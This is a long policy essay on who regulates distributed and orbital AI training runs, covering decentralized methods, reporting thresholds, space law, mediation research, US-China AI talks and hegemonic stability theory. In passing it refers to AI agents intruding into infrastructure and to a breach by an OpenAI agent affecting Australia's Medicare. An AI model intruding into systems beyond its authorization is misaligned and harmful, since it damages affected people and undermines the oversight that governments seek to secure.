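According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips in an ordinary training run update each other several times a second, which needs far faster connections than the internet provides between continents. DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google published in 2023, reduces this traffic by letting each site work alone for longer:

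1. Every site receives a copy of the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500.
3. The sites work out how far their parameters have moved and share those differences.
4. The system averages the differences, updates the common model and sends it back to every site.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and three sites move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.86. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14, which average 0.10, so in the simplest version all three sites continue from 0.90. DiLoCo also carries over part of the earlier changes, which produces better models.

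Splitting training across many sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight harmed the model about as much as losing a third of the computation. A rough extrapolation suggests that with 10,000 sites, a developer would need six times as much computation to reach the same quality. A company that can afford one large data centre therefore has good reason to build it.

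### The largest runs so far

The best-documented training run across borders is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect organised in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 112 H100 chips working at once in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. The sites trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time. Sharing the results worldwide then took nearly eight minutes, so the chips spent 83 per cent of the time training.

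By 2026 the method had become more efficient. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes of training followed by only 70 seconds of communication, for a model seven times as large. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. At least 70 took part in all, but the researchers counted them by blockchain identity, which does not reveal the country a machine is in.

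The last column of this table is a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words in the training text).

| Run | Where | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Five countries | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | At least 70 participants, over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
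| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 contributors' machines, over the internet | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | Five data centres in the United States | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which divides the model itself among the machines, so no participant holds all of it. Orion-100B does the same. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the infrastructure globally distributed, but all five data centres were in one country. The company stopped the run after about two days to save money.

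0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a model with 107 billion parameters, which it says it trained in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. Its press release compares the model with Covenant-72B only by parameter count, which is a poor measure of a training run. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but training it took about 1/700 as much computation.

Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs by documented computation. Its training computation was about 5 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and half a per cent of California's threshold for frontier models. On general tests, it scores about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark says in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looks old-fashioned in 2026.

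In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Between two of the runs in the table, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, computation grew more slowly, about eightfold in 16 months or nearly fivefold a year, which would not close the gap. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI also doubts that volunteers and small companies will collect enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

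A more plausible route to the frontier is for a large company to divide a run among its own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI finds that a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites is feasible, but expects developers to enlarge single sites first. Google DeepMind has another reason to separate clusters, since a failed chip can stall every chip working in step with it. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a single group did useful work 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for 16 independent groups.

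Training can be distributed without crossing a border. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports results for a 12-billion-parameter model trained with this method in four regions of the United States, the only country that hosted the training. No public evidence shows that a frontier run has been divided among countries, so for frontier models this is still a future problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) observes that governments can oversee large single data centres more easily than scattered computers.

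### Three host states, each below its threshold

Suppose a Canadian developer trains one model with chips in Norway, Chile and Kenya. Each host state has a law that requires a report on any training above a certain number of calculations. (The laws and figures are invented.)

| Host state | Calculations on its territory | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 6 × 10^24 | 10 × 10^24 |
| Chile | 5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
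| Kenya | 4 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Total | 15 × 10^24 | |

If each government counts only the calculations at the site on its territory, none receives a report, even though the whole run is one and a half times the EU's threshold. Counting all of the developer's calculations together gives a total of 15 × 10^24, which exceeds all three thresholds. Counting all linked sites together gives the same total here, but the two methods give different results if other companies are involved or the sites train different models.

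| What the law adds up | One company, one model | Three companies, one shared model | One company, three unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at each site | No reports | No reports | No reports |
| All training by the same developer | Reports to all three states | No reports | Reports to all three states |
| Training at all sites linked by the same run | Reports to all three states | Reports to all three states | No reports |

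Counting linked sites together fits the purpose best, because the result depends on the model being trained and not on how companies divide the work. The American rule on remote access also combines linked data centres, though it measures the capacity of their chips. The European and Californian thresholds count all the computation used to train a model, so dividing the run does not lower the total.

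Norway could justify counting the computation done in Chile and Kenya, because training in Norway triggers the duty to report. This is the "territorial extension" that Scott defends in EU law. But Norway could inspect only its own site, and closing that site would stop only 40 per cent of the computation. Canada, as the developer's home state, could order the company to stop training at all three sites. Dividing a run among host states therefore makes the home state more important, unless three companies from different countries share the work.

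When a training run is open to volunteers, it can also be hard to decide who the developer is. In Covenant-72B, participants supplied the chips, but the organisers designed the model, supplied the data and published the result. A court would probably consider the organisers first as the developer, and could then treat the participants as suppliers of computing power.

Legislators must also decide which calculations count as training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from its own attempts at tasks, generated on contributors' machines around the world. According to Epoch AI, generating these attempts used four times as much computation as updating the model. A law that counted only the updates would miss four-fifths of the total. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act avoids this by including computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as generating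 synthetic data.

### What is in orbit by December 2026

Satellites attract AI companies because some orbits get nearly constant sunlight and there are no local residents to oppose construction. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 chip, the first in space according to IEEE Spectrum. Starcloud says the satellite became the first spacecraft to train a language model that December, using nanoGPT, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's software for training small models.

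The standard nanoGPT configuration has about 124 million parameters. If Starcloud used that size, its model was about 580 times smaller than Covenant-72B. A single H100 running continuously at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 800 years to reach the EU's threshold.

Google followed in 2026 with a test satellite that carries four of its own AI chips. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips together have about the computing power of one server and answer simple queries. They can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, because a satellite can shed heat only by radiating it.

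Everything larger is still a plan. SpaceX has applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio frequencies, for up to a million data centre satellites. Scripps News and Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν* both describe the application, but neither reports an approval. Elon Musk expects the first launch in the last quarter of 2027. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented the satellites' computing platform. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) calls it Kyber Galaxy. The platform is a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system that the two companies redesigned for space, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026).

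Another American start-up, Orbital, plans to launch its first satellite in April 2027. TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres* reports that the company is also seeking FCC approval for a constellation. Cash-Online's *Orbital plant erste Testmission für KI-Rechenzentren im All* explains that Orbital intends to answer users' queries rather than train models, because it thinks training needs thousands of closely connected chips. DiLoCo weakens that objection. The system that Musk described has 72 processors, nine times the number Covenant-72B required of each participant, so a group of such satellites might one day share a training run, though nobody has demonstrated this.

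### The state of registry

No state owns any part of outer space, but satellites still fall under a state's jurisdiction. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that has a space object on its registry retains "jurisdiction and control" over it. The Registration Convention of 1975 allows only a launching state to register an object. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, they must agree on which one will register the object.

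*Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a project for which this could matter, a constellation of 50 Earth observation satellites with UAE financing and a base in France. If an American rocket launched them from Florida, the United States would be a launching state. France might be one too if it procured the launch, and the UAE's status would depend on whether it had done more than provide money. Whichever state registered the satellites would have jurisdiction over computations aboard them. There is no comparable procedure for choosing one state when a training run is split among Norway, Chile and Kenya. However, the counting problem would return if a run used satellites registered in different states.

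Article VI also makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those carried out by companies, and requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities there. If OpenAI's agent had run on an American satellite, Australia would have had a better argument that the United States was responsible, even without evidence that American officials had directed the test. Australia would still have had to show that the intrusion broke an international rule, and lawyers disagree about how far Article VI treats private conduct as the state's own.

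The treaty does not specify what supervision of a computing satellite must include. An FCC licence mainly covers radio frequencies and matters such as debris, and no federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier training. The United States could therefore have clear jurisdiction over a training run in orbit but no rule for it. The register would reveal little to other governments, because the Convention requires only basic details such as the orbit and the object's "general function".

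Registration also leaves other grounds of jurisdiction in place. California could apply SB 53 to a developer in San Francisco that trained in orbit, and the EU could set conditions for selling the model in Europe. Whether copyright law applies in orbit is less certain. In 1990 Congress extended American patent law to inventions made or used on space objects under American jurisdiction, but the Copyright Act has no matching clause. A developer that copied photographs only in orbit could argue that no country's copyright law applied to the copying.

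### Satellites and flags of convenience

Ships have a similar system. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the country that registered it. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between the ship and that state, but open registries such as those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register ships whose owners have little other connection with the country. These three registries hold more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage.

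A shipowner can choose a flag with low taxes and light rules, and a registry that depends on fees has a reason not to drive owners away. Some open registries enforce international standards well, but an owner can also keep a flag whose government has little practical control over the ship. This is possible because the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in the *Saiga* case in 1999 that other states cannot challenge a ship's registration on the ground that it lacks a genuine link to the flag state.

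Satellite operators have less freedom to do this, because only a launching state can register a satellite and any launching state may have to pay for damage the satellite causes. But a company could set up a subsidiary in a country with few rules and have that country procure the launch. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans for more than 300,000 satellites with the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies. The project was linked to E-Space, a foreign-founded company. The filing did not register any satellites, but it suggests that a small state can use its legal position to support a very large constellation.

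Governments compensate for flag states' weak enforcement by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports. A data centre satellite never enters a port, so other states would have to act through the company's staff and assets on Earth, the ground stations that exchange data with the satellite, or the supply of chips and launches. The United States is especially well placed to do this because Nvidia and SpaceX are both based there.

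## What research on mediation says about third parties in these disputes

The governments in these disputes have mostly given orders, protested, sued or negotiated directly, but they could also ask an outsider for help. *Knowledge production on mediation* (Hellmüller, 2023) quotes a standard definition by the political scientist Jacob Bercovitch. Under it, a mediator tries to change the parties' perceptions or behaviour without using force or "invoking the authority of law". A court that ruled on who may regulate a training run in Johor would therefore not be mediating. The parties to a mediation, by contrast, can always refuse the result.

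### What mediators do and when parties accept them

In *International Mediation in Theory and Practice* (1985), Saadia Touval and I. William Zartman distinguish three roles for mediators. A communicator carries messages between parties that cannot or will not talk. A formulator proposes terms. A manipulator uses rewards and punishments to make an agreement more attractive than continued conflict.

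Suppose the United States demands the customer records of a Malaysian data centre and Malaysia refuses. A communicator might discover that Malaysia objects to handing over names but not to disclosing the number of chips. A formulator might propose that Malaysian auditors compare the names with an American list and report only the matches. A manipulator might offer to pay for the audits, or threaten to move its own cloud business elsewhere if Malaysia rejects them.

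Touval and Zartman do not expect mediators to be neutral, because a government that puts money and prestige into someone else's dispute usually wants something from it. *Third Party Characteristics, Territory and the Mediation of Militarized Interstate Disputes* (2006) finds strong links between third parties' interests and territorial disputes in particular. A party may still accept a mediator that favours its opponent if the mediator can win concessions from that opponent. Egypt accepted American mediation with Israel in the 1970s for this reason, although the United States was arming Israel.

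The timing of mediation also matters. In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985), Zartman argues that parties start to negotiate seriously when they perceive a "mutually hurting stalemate", in which neither side can win by escalating and both find the deadlock painful. They must also believe that negotiation could offer a way out. He treats these perceptions as necessary for negotiations to begin, but they do not guarantee success. Critics object that it is easy to call a moment ripe after talks have succeeded. Zartman answers that researchers can look for evidence beforehand, such as leaders' statements about the harm of continuing.

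In *Third-party diplomacy*, Gehrmann (2019) doubts that hurting stalemates are the main opportunity for mediation. In his mathematical model of war, the two sides could negotiate peace by themselves in about a quarter of the possible balances of military strength. Hurting stalemates make up only 2.7 per cent of the possible balances, while cases in which one side is weak and cases in which both are weak make up about 11 per cent each. These figures are shares of the balances in the model, not of real wars. The model does not refute Zartman's theory, because it describes military strength and his theory is about what leaders believe.

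The dispute over rented chips does not look ripe on Zartman's test. The American rule hurts Chinese developers, but it has done the United States little harm so far, and Malaysia has chosen to comply. That could change. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the trade truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027 and that new Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, would wreck the truce. Such controls would hurt American manufacturers and give Washington a stronger reason to bargain over chips.

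### Why a biased mediator can be believed

Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) gives a reason to prefer a biased mediator, even one with no leverage. Many conflicts happen because one side does not know how determined the other is. A mediator who knows could tell that side, but the advice is useful only if that side believes it.

Suppose the United States wants to inspect a foreign data centre. It can demand full inspection, including customer records, or partial inspection, which covers only the building and the number of chips. On an invented scale, full inspection is worth 80 to Washington if the host state accepts it and 30 if the host refuses. Partial inspection is worth 50, and the host always accepts it. Washington thinks the host is equally likely to yield to the full demand or refuse it, so the full demand is worth, on average:

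0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55

This is more than 50, so Washington makes the full demand, and half the time it gets no inspection. It would prefer partial inspection only if it thought the host was less than 40 per cent likely to yield.

A mediator who knows the host well now offers advice. Its information is right nine times out of ten.

| What the mediator's information suggests | Average value of the full demand | Value of the partial demand | Risk that the host refuses the full demand |
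|---|---|---|---|
| The host will yield | 75 | 50 | 10% |
| The host will refuse | 35 | 50 | 90% |

If the mediator reports honestly and Washington believes the mediator, Washington makes the full demand only when the host will probably yield. Washington's average result rises from 55 to 62.5, and the talks fail in 5 per cent of cases instead of 50.

But a mediator who wants only peace will not report honestly. Even when the host will probably yield, a full demand carries a 10 per cent risk of failure and a partial demand carries none. This mediator therefore always reports that the host will refuse. Washington understands the incentive, ignores the report and makes the full demand anyway. (The mediator's slight uncertainty matters here. If it were certain that the host would yield, the truth would carry no risk.)

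A mediator who shares Washington's interests has no reason to lie, because it wants Washington to make the full demand when that is worth 75 and to hold back when it is worth only 35. It can still be honest if it also dislikes failure for its own sake. Even if it counted each refusal as an extra loss of 100 points, a full demand on a host that will probably yield would be worth 65 to it, more than the 50 from holding back. Washington can therefore believe this mediator when it advises restraint.

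By this logic, Malaysia would have trouble persuading Washington that Southeast Asian operators will never hand over their customers' names, because Malaysia would benefit from a milder demand whether or not the claim was true. Washington would be more likely to believe the same warning from Japan, which restricts its own exports of chipmaking equipment and has similar worries about China. China would likewise give more weight to a friendly government's advice that the Americans would not back down.

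Kydd's argument applies when the parties are uncertain how far the other side will go. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), he examines parties that fear the other will cheat and finds that a mediator without a strong bias is more useful. Robert Rauchhaus concludes in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) that biased mediators can succeed but impartial ones generally do better. One reason to expect this is that a mediator who hopes to be invited again has a reputation to protect. The example omits this incentive because it involves only one meeting.

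In Kydd's model, a biased mediator persuades the side it favours. When the mediator is powerful, bias can instead put pressure on the other side. Katja Favretto's *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?* (2009) studies major powers that can impose a settlement by force. In her model, a power that strongly favours one side is more likely to carry out its threats, so the other side believes them and tends to settle. If the power cares little about either side, the parties may gamble that it will stay out.

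Gehrmann separates mediation, which both parties request, from persuasion and imposition, which a strong outsider undertakes on its own initiative, so he would not call Favretto's intervener a mediator. He also thinks a third party powerful enough to impose terms cannot credibly promise not to. This would be a problem if the United States tried to mediate between, say, Malaysia and a Chinese cloud customer, because both would know that it could withhold chips if it disliked the result.

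### What happened when mediators tried

Kyle Beardsley, David Quinn, Bidisha Biswas and Jonathan Wilkenfeld statistically compared the results of the three roles in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (2006). They used the International Crisis Behavior project's database of crises between states since the end of the First World War. For each mediated crisis, they recorded whether the mediator had only helped the parties communicate, which they call facilitation, or had also proposed terms or used leverage.

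Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped end the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce longer-term tension, which the database measures by whether the same opponents had another crisis within five years. The researchers suggest that mediators should combine the styles.

In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), Beardsley measured the time from the end of one crisis to the start of the next between the same states, using a method that allowed the effect of mediation to change over the years. Mediation made peace more secure at first, but states that had used a mediator later became more likely to return to crisis, especially if the mediator had relied on leverage.

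His first reason is that a mediator's rewards and threats weaken when its attention moves elsewhere. His second is that parties that rely on a mediator to run the negotiation learn less about what the other side will accept. In an AI dispute, a mediator might persuade a host state to admit foreign inspectors by financing a power station. Once the station was running, the host would have less reason to keep letting the inspectors in.

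This evidence is observational. Mediators often take on disputes that were already hard to settle, and that alone could explain why some of the settlements collapse. Beardsley adjusts for differences between the crises, but he cannot rule out the effects of differences that the database does not record.

The 2025 border war between Thailand and Cambodia fits the pattern. After several days of fighting in July, President Trump told both governments that he would not make trade deals with them until they stopped. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, who was chairing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), then hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire. Trump used leverage, while Anwar mainly provided a meeting place and a channel for communication. The two countries signed a fuller agreement in October. Thailand suspended it in November after a landmine injured its soldiers,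 and heavy fighting resumed in December.

Repeated attempts can still help. Michael Greig and Paul Diehl, cited in Owsiak's *Paths to Peace* (2011), found that rival states may need time to "soften up" before they take diplomacy seriously. Owsiak himself studied third-party efforts in militarised disputes between 1946 and 2001. The first outsider to step in usually tried to help the parties resolve the dispute, but later efforts were often limited to public appeals for peace. Outsiders seldom used more demanding methods such as legal proceedings or peacekeeping.

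Almost all of this evidence comes from wars and armed crises, which are also the focus of Hellmüller's review. She searched 22 leading journals, reviewed 64 articles from the two that publish most on mediation, and found that most of the work was statistical or game-theoretic. None of the studies described here tests whether mediation can settle which government regulates a company.

### The American and Chinese dialogue on AI

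The most important direct talks on AI in 2026 were between the United States and China. On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped the dialogue would produce common procedures for runaway AI agents and for attacks by groups outside government control, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

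China's Commerce Ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under that trade arrangement, but officials from both countries had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit to the United States that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents.

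On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. A stolen model, a break-in by an AI agent and a market crash would need different officials.

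Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements included this. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

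The published accounts of these meetings mention no mediator. Bessent and He negotiated directly, and Trump described the result as "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined the two leaders for a separate meeting in Shenzhen, which produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. Somebody may have carried messages in private, but the two governments had little need for that because they already had regular trade talks and military channels. Their navies and air forces met in Shanghai that week to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

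UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. No public account of a meeting on that date had appeared by early December.

The announced agenda does not include jurisdiction over training. The American rule on remote access appeared only days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry asked to consult with Washington about it, not for an outsider's help, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. After the summit, Bessent said approvingly that "the remote access has been curtailed", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The two governments were therefore willing to discuss accidents while still disagreeing about who may rent chips in Johor.

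Private mediators have been involved before official talks began. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists and policy experts from American AI companies had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a conflict mediation organisation, acted as a communicator, arranging the meetings with the knowledge of both governments. The first official talks followed within months, but no public evidence shows that the private meetings caused them.

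### Singapore, ASEAN, the Gulf states and the United Nations

A mediator in a dispute over AI training would need access to both governments, and leverage would help. However, the outsiders with the most access are often parties to the dispute themselves.

| Possible mediator | Access to Washington and Beijing | Leverage over them | Its own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Good relations with both | Little | Its companies need American licences for chips |
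| ASEAN | Regular meetings with both | Little, and its members must agree | Four members are on the American licensing list |
| United Arab Emirates | Close to Washington, and sells oil to China | Some, through investment | Its AI campus needs American chips |
| United Nations | Both are permanent members of the Security Council | None without their consent | No chips or data centres in dispute |

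Singapore has the best record as a communicator. It hosted Trump's first meeting with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 AI researchers, including people from American and Chinese institutions. They produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which lists technical problems on which rivals might safely cooperate.

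Singapore, however, is a party to the dispute over chips. It is the home state of Megaspeed's parent company, it is investigating the chip trade in its territory, and the American rule singles it out. It could help both sides check facts about a data centre in Singapore, but Beijing might suspect it of trying to please Washington to keep its supply of chips, and Washington might suspect it of protecting its own cloud companies.

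ASEAN has even less freedom. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a common position. Four members need American licences for chips. The Philippines, which chairs the association in 2026, is a military ally of the United States and has a maritime dispute with China. ASEAN's guide to AI governance is voluntary. ASEAN could more plausibly help its members agree on how data centres should identify their customers, so that Malaysia and Singapore give Washington the same answer. This would reduce the number of disputes without anyone mediating between the great powers.

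Qatar has the most mediation experience of the Gulf states. It hosted the talks that led to the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban. The UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. Both countries have invested in AI companies. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. Such investments bring meetings with executives but no control over American export policy.

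In Kydd's terms, the UAE's closeness to Washington on security rules could be an advantage. Washington might believe Emirati officials who said that an inspection demand would drive a host state towards Chinese suppliers, provided the host was not the UAE itself. Beijing would be less likely to trust what they said.

The United Nations is the least compromised candidate for mediator because it doesn't own or want the chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance. Both deal only with non-military uses, and neither can give governments orders. The panel could still help as a formulator, for example by writing a definition of an AI incident that the United States and China could adopt for their hotline.

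The UN has also organised joint inspections by countries at war. In 2022 the UN and Turkey brokered an agreement that let Ukraine export grain by sea during the war with Russia. Joint teams of Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors checked the ships near Istanbul. Similar teams could in principle check chips in a data centre. But Russia ended the arrangement after a year by refusing to renew it, and the UN could not compel Russia to stay.

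US opposition is the main obstacle to a larger UN role. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The US veto would also stop the Security Council from imposing anything.

States with leverage over both the United States and China tend to have chosen a side. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could make threats that would matter to both countries. But it already restricts ASML's exports to China, after American pressure. China would have little reason to accept the Netherlands as a mediator unless it expected the Dutch to win concessions from their American ally, as Egypt expected the United States to win concessions from Israel.

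### What carries over to disputes about regulation

A communicator is most useful when an accident could look like an attack. In AFP's report in The Straits Times on the safety talks, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asks how either government could convince the other that it had not ordered this. The accused government could deny it directly, but it would also have reason to deny a deliberate attack. An outside technical team that both sides trusted could examine the logs and report whether the agent had followed instructions. Each government would have to let the team see some of a company's records, which neither has promised to do.

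Kydd's reasoning also applies to disputes between a company and an affected state. After the Medicare breach, Australia had to rely on OpenAI for most of the evidence. An expert paid by OpenAI would have an incentive to find little harm, so a reassuring report would convince few Australians. The same report would be more credible from an expert chosen by Australia who had no wish to protect the company. OpenAI could accept such an expert under a confidentiality agreement without conceding that Australia may inspect its servers whenever it likes.

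Mediators may find it easier to propose a compromise over regulation than over territory, because the parties can divide a regulatory power into parts. For example, the European Union wants to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and the United States worries about what leaves the country. A mediator could propose that European evaluators run agreed tests on computers in America and take home only the results. Both governments would keep their legal claims. Failure would also be less dangerous than in a ceasefire, where people die, because the governments could change the tests the next month.

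The idea of ripeness applies less well to these disputes. Armies in a stalemate suffer every day, but a disagreement about jurisdiction can last for years without hurting either government much. The harm often falls on others, such as a Malaysian operator that loses a tenant but takes no part in summit talks. Courts can supply a deadline instead. GEMA and OpenAI know that judges will decide their dispute over song lyrics if they cannot agree, which gives both a reason to settle. Owsiak's finding that outsiders rarely use legal means comes from militarised disputes, so it is a poor guide to a field where companies routinely sue each other.

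Beardsley's warning about pressure applies here. A host state that accepted inspections only to obtain American chips might lose interest once Chinese chips were good enough. In AI, even a settlement that both sides liked could become outdated within a year if it relied on a fixed number of chips or calculations. A mediator could plan for this by including a review date, though each review would also give a dissatisfied party a chance to leave.

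A mediated settlement binds only those who accept it. If the United States, China and Malaysia agreed on who may inspect the hypothetical training run in Johor, the European Union and any state harmed by the run could still press their own claims. The mediator would have to include every government with a serious claim or leave some claims unsettled.

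## Whether a dominant power settles such disputes

Parties to a dispute may refuse a settlement that a mediator offers, but a hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to set and uphold rules for others in some field, can penalize them for refusing. According to hegemonic stability theory, an international order is more stable when one dominant state sustains it. Economists and political scientists developed the theory in the 1970s to explain trade and finance. If it also holds for AI, the United States might be able to use its control of advanced chips to end disputes over training without a treaty or a court.

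### A leader that pays or a leader that profits

The theory began with the economist Charles Kindleberger's explanation of the Great Depression, which *A Really Big Question* (Cohen, 2008) recounts in its history of the debate. Kindleberger thought a stable world economy needed one country to keep its market open to imports, lend abroad during slumps and supply emergency money in a crisis. Britain had done this in the late nineteenth century but could no longer afford to by 1929, and the United States had the money but was unwilling.

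In Kindleberger's account, stability is a public good. A country can benefit from it without contributing, and doing so leaves no less for others. Each country is therefore tempted to let the others contribute, and the leader has to contribute more than its share.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin also thought an open world economy needed a dominant state, but he expected that state to build an order that served its own interests, and thought it might force others to help pay for it. He expected rising powers to then try to change the rules for as long as they thought they would gain more than they would lose by trying.

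Applied to AI training, Kindleberger's version of hegemonic stability theory implies that the United States would pay for inspections that protect everyone from dangerous training runs. Gilpin's version implies that the United States would decide who may train frontier models, mainly for its own benefit, and leave much of the cost to other countries.

The historical evidence for either version is mixed. Stephen Krasner, another founder of the theory, found that dominance explained the openness of trade in only three of the six periods he studied between 1820 and the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the interwar years and the post-war monetary system. As Cohen summarises the results, dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient to explain why monetary orders rose and fell. In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) still called the theory the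 most prominent approach among American political scientists to economic relations between the advanced capitalist countries.

### Keohane and institutions without a hegemon

Robert Keohane gave the theory its name in 1980 but did not accept it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, governments' policies happen to suit one another, so none has to change. Cooperation begins with an actual or potential conflict and requires governments to adjust their policies, sometimes under threat. An international regime can help them do this. It is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which governments' expectations converge.

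A hegemon often helps to create such a regime, but Keohane argues that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they can survive after the hegemon weakens. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible*, Keohane (2016) looks back on this argument and describes hegemony as the ability to make and enforce the rules.

Keohane's argument offers limited help with AI training, because no international regime yet determines who may regulate a training run. Governments would have to create a regime rather than maintain an existing one. Keohane thinks they can do this without a dominant power if their shared interests are strong enough.

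### Sharing the cost of inspections

Several states could replace a hegemon, but a single state will fund a shared system alone if it gains enough. Suppose an inspection system for large training runs costs 10, on an invented scale, and every state benefits whether or not it pays. A state that gains 12 will pay the whole cost because it is still 2 better off. If two smaller states gain 3 each, they pay nothing and each ends up 3 better off, which is more than the leader's 2.

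Now suppose the largest gains are 7, 6 and 5. No state will pay alone, since even the first would lose 3. A strict version of hegemonic stability theory would predict no inspections. But any two of these states together gain more than the system costs:

7 + 6 = 13

7 + 5 = 12

6 + 5 = 11

If the first two split the cost equally, they end up 2 and 1 better off. Each can promise to pay on condition that the other does, so neither can leave the other to pay the full cost.

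Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, concludes that leadership by a hegemon is only a special case of international cooperation. He also argues that a hegemon's decline can leave states better off as a group, with the benefits shared more fairly.

This could happen in the example if a better inspection system cost 7 more and raised every state's gain by half. The hegemon would gain only 6 from the improvement, so it would keep the basic system, and the smaller states, used to paying nothing, might not offer the difference. The three states with gains of 7, 6 and 5 already share costs and would together gain 9, so they could afford the improvement.

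| | One state gains 12, two gain 3 each | States gain 7, 6 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| System they build | Basic | Improved |
| Total gain | 18 | 27 |
| Total cost | 10 | 17 |
| Net gain for the group | 8 | 10 |

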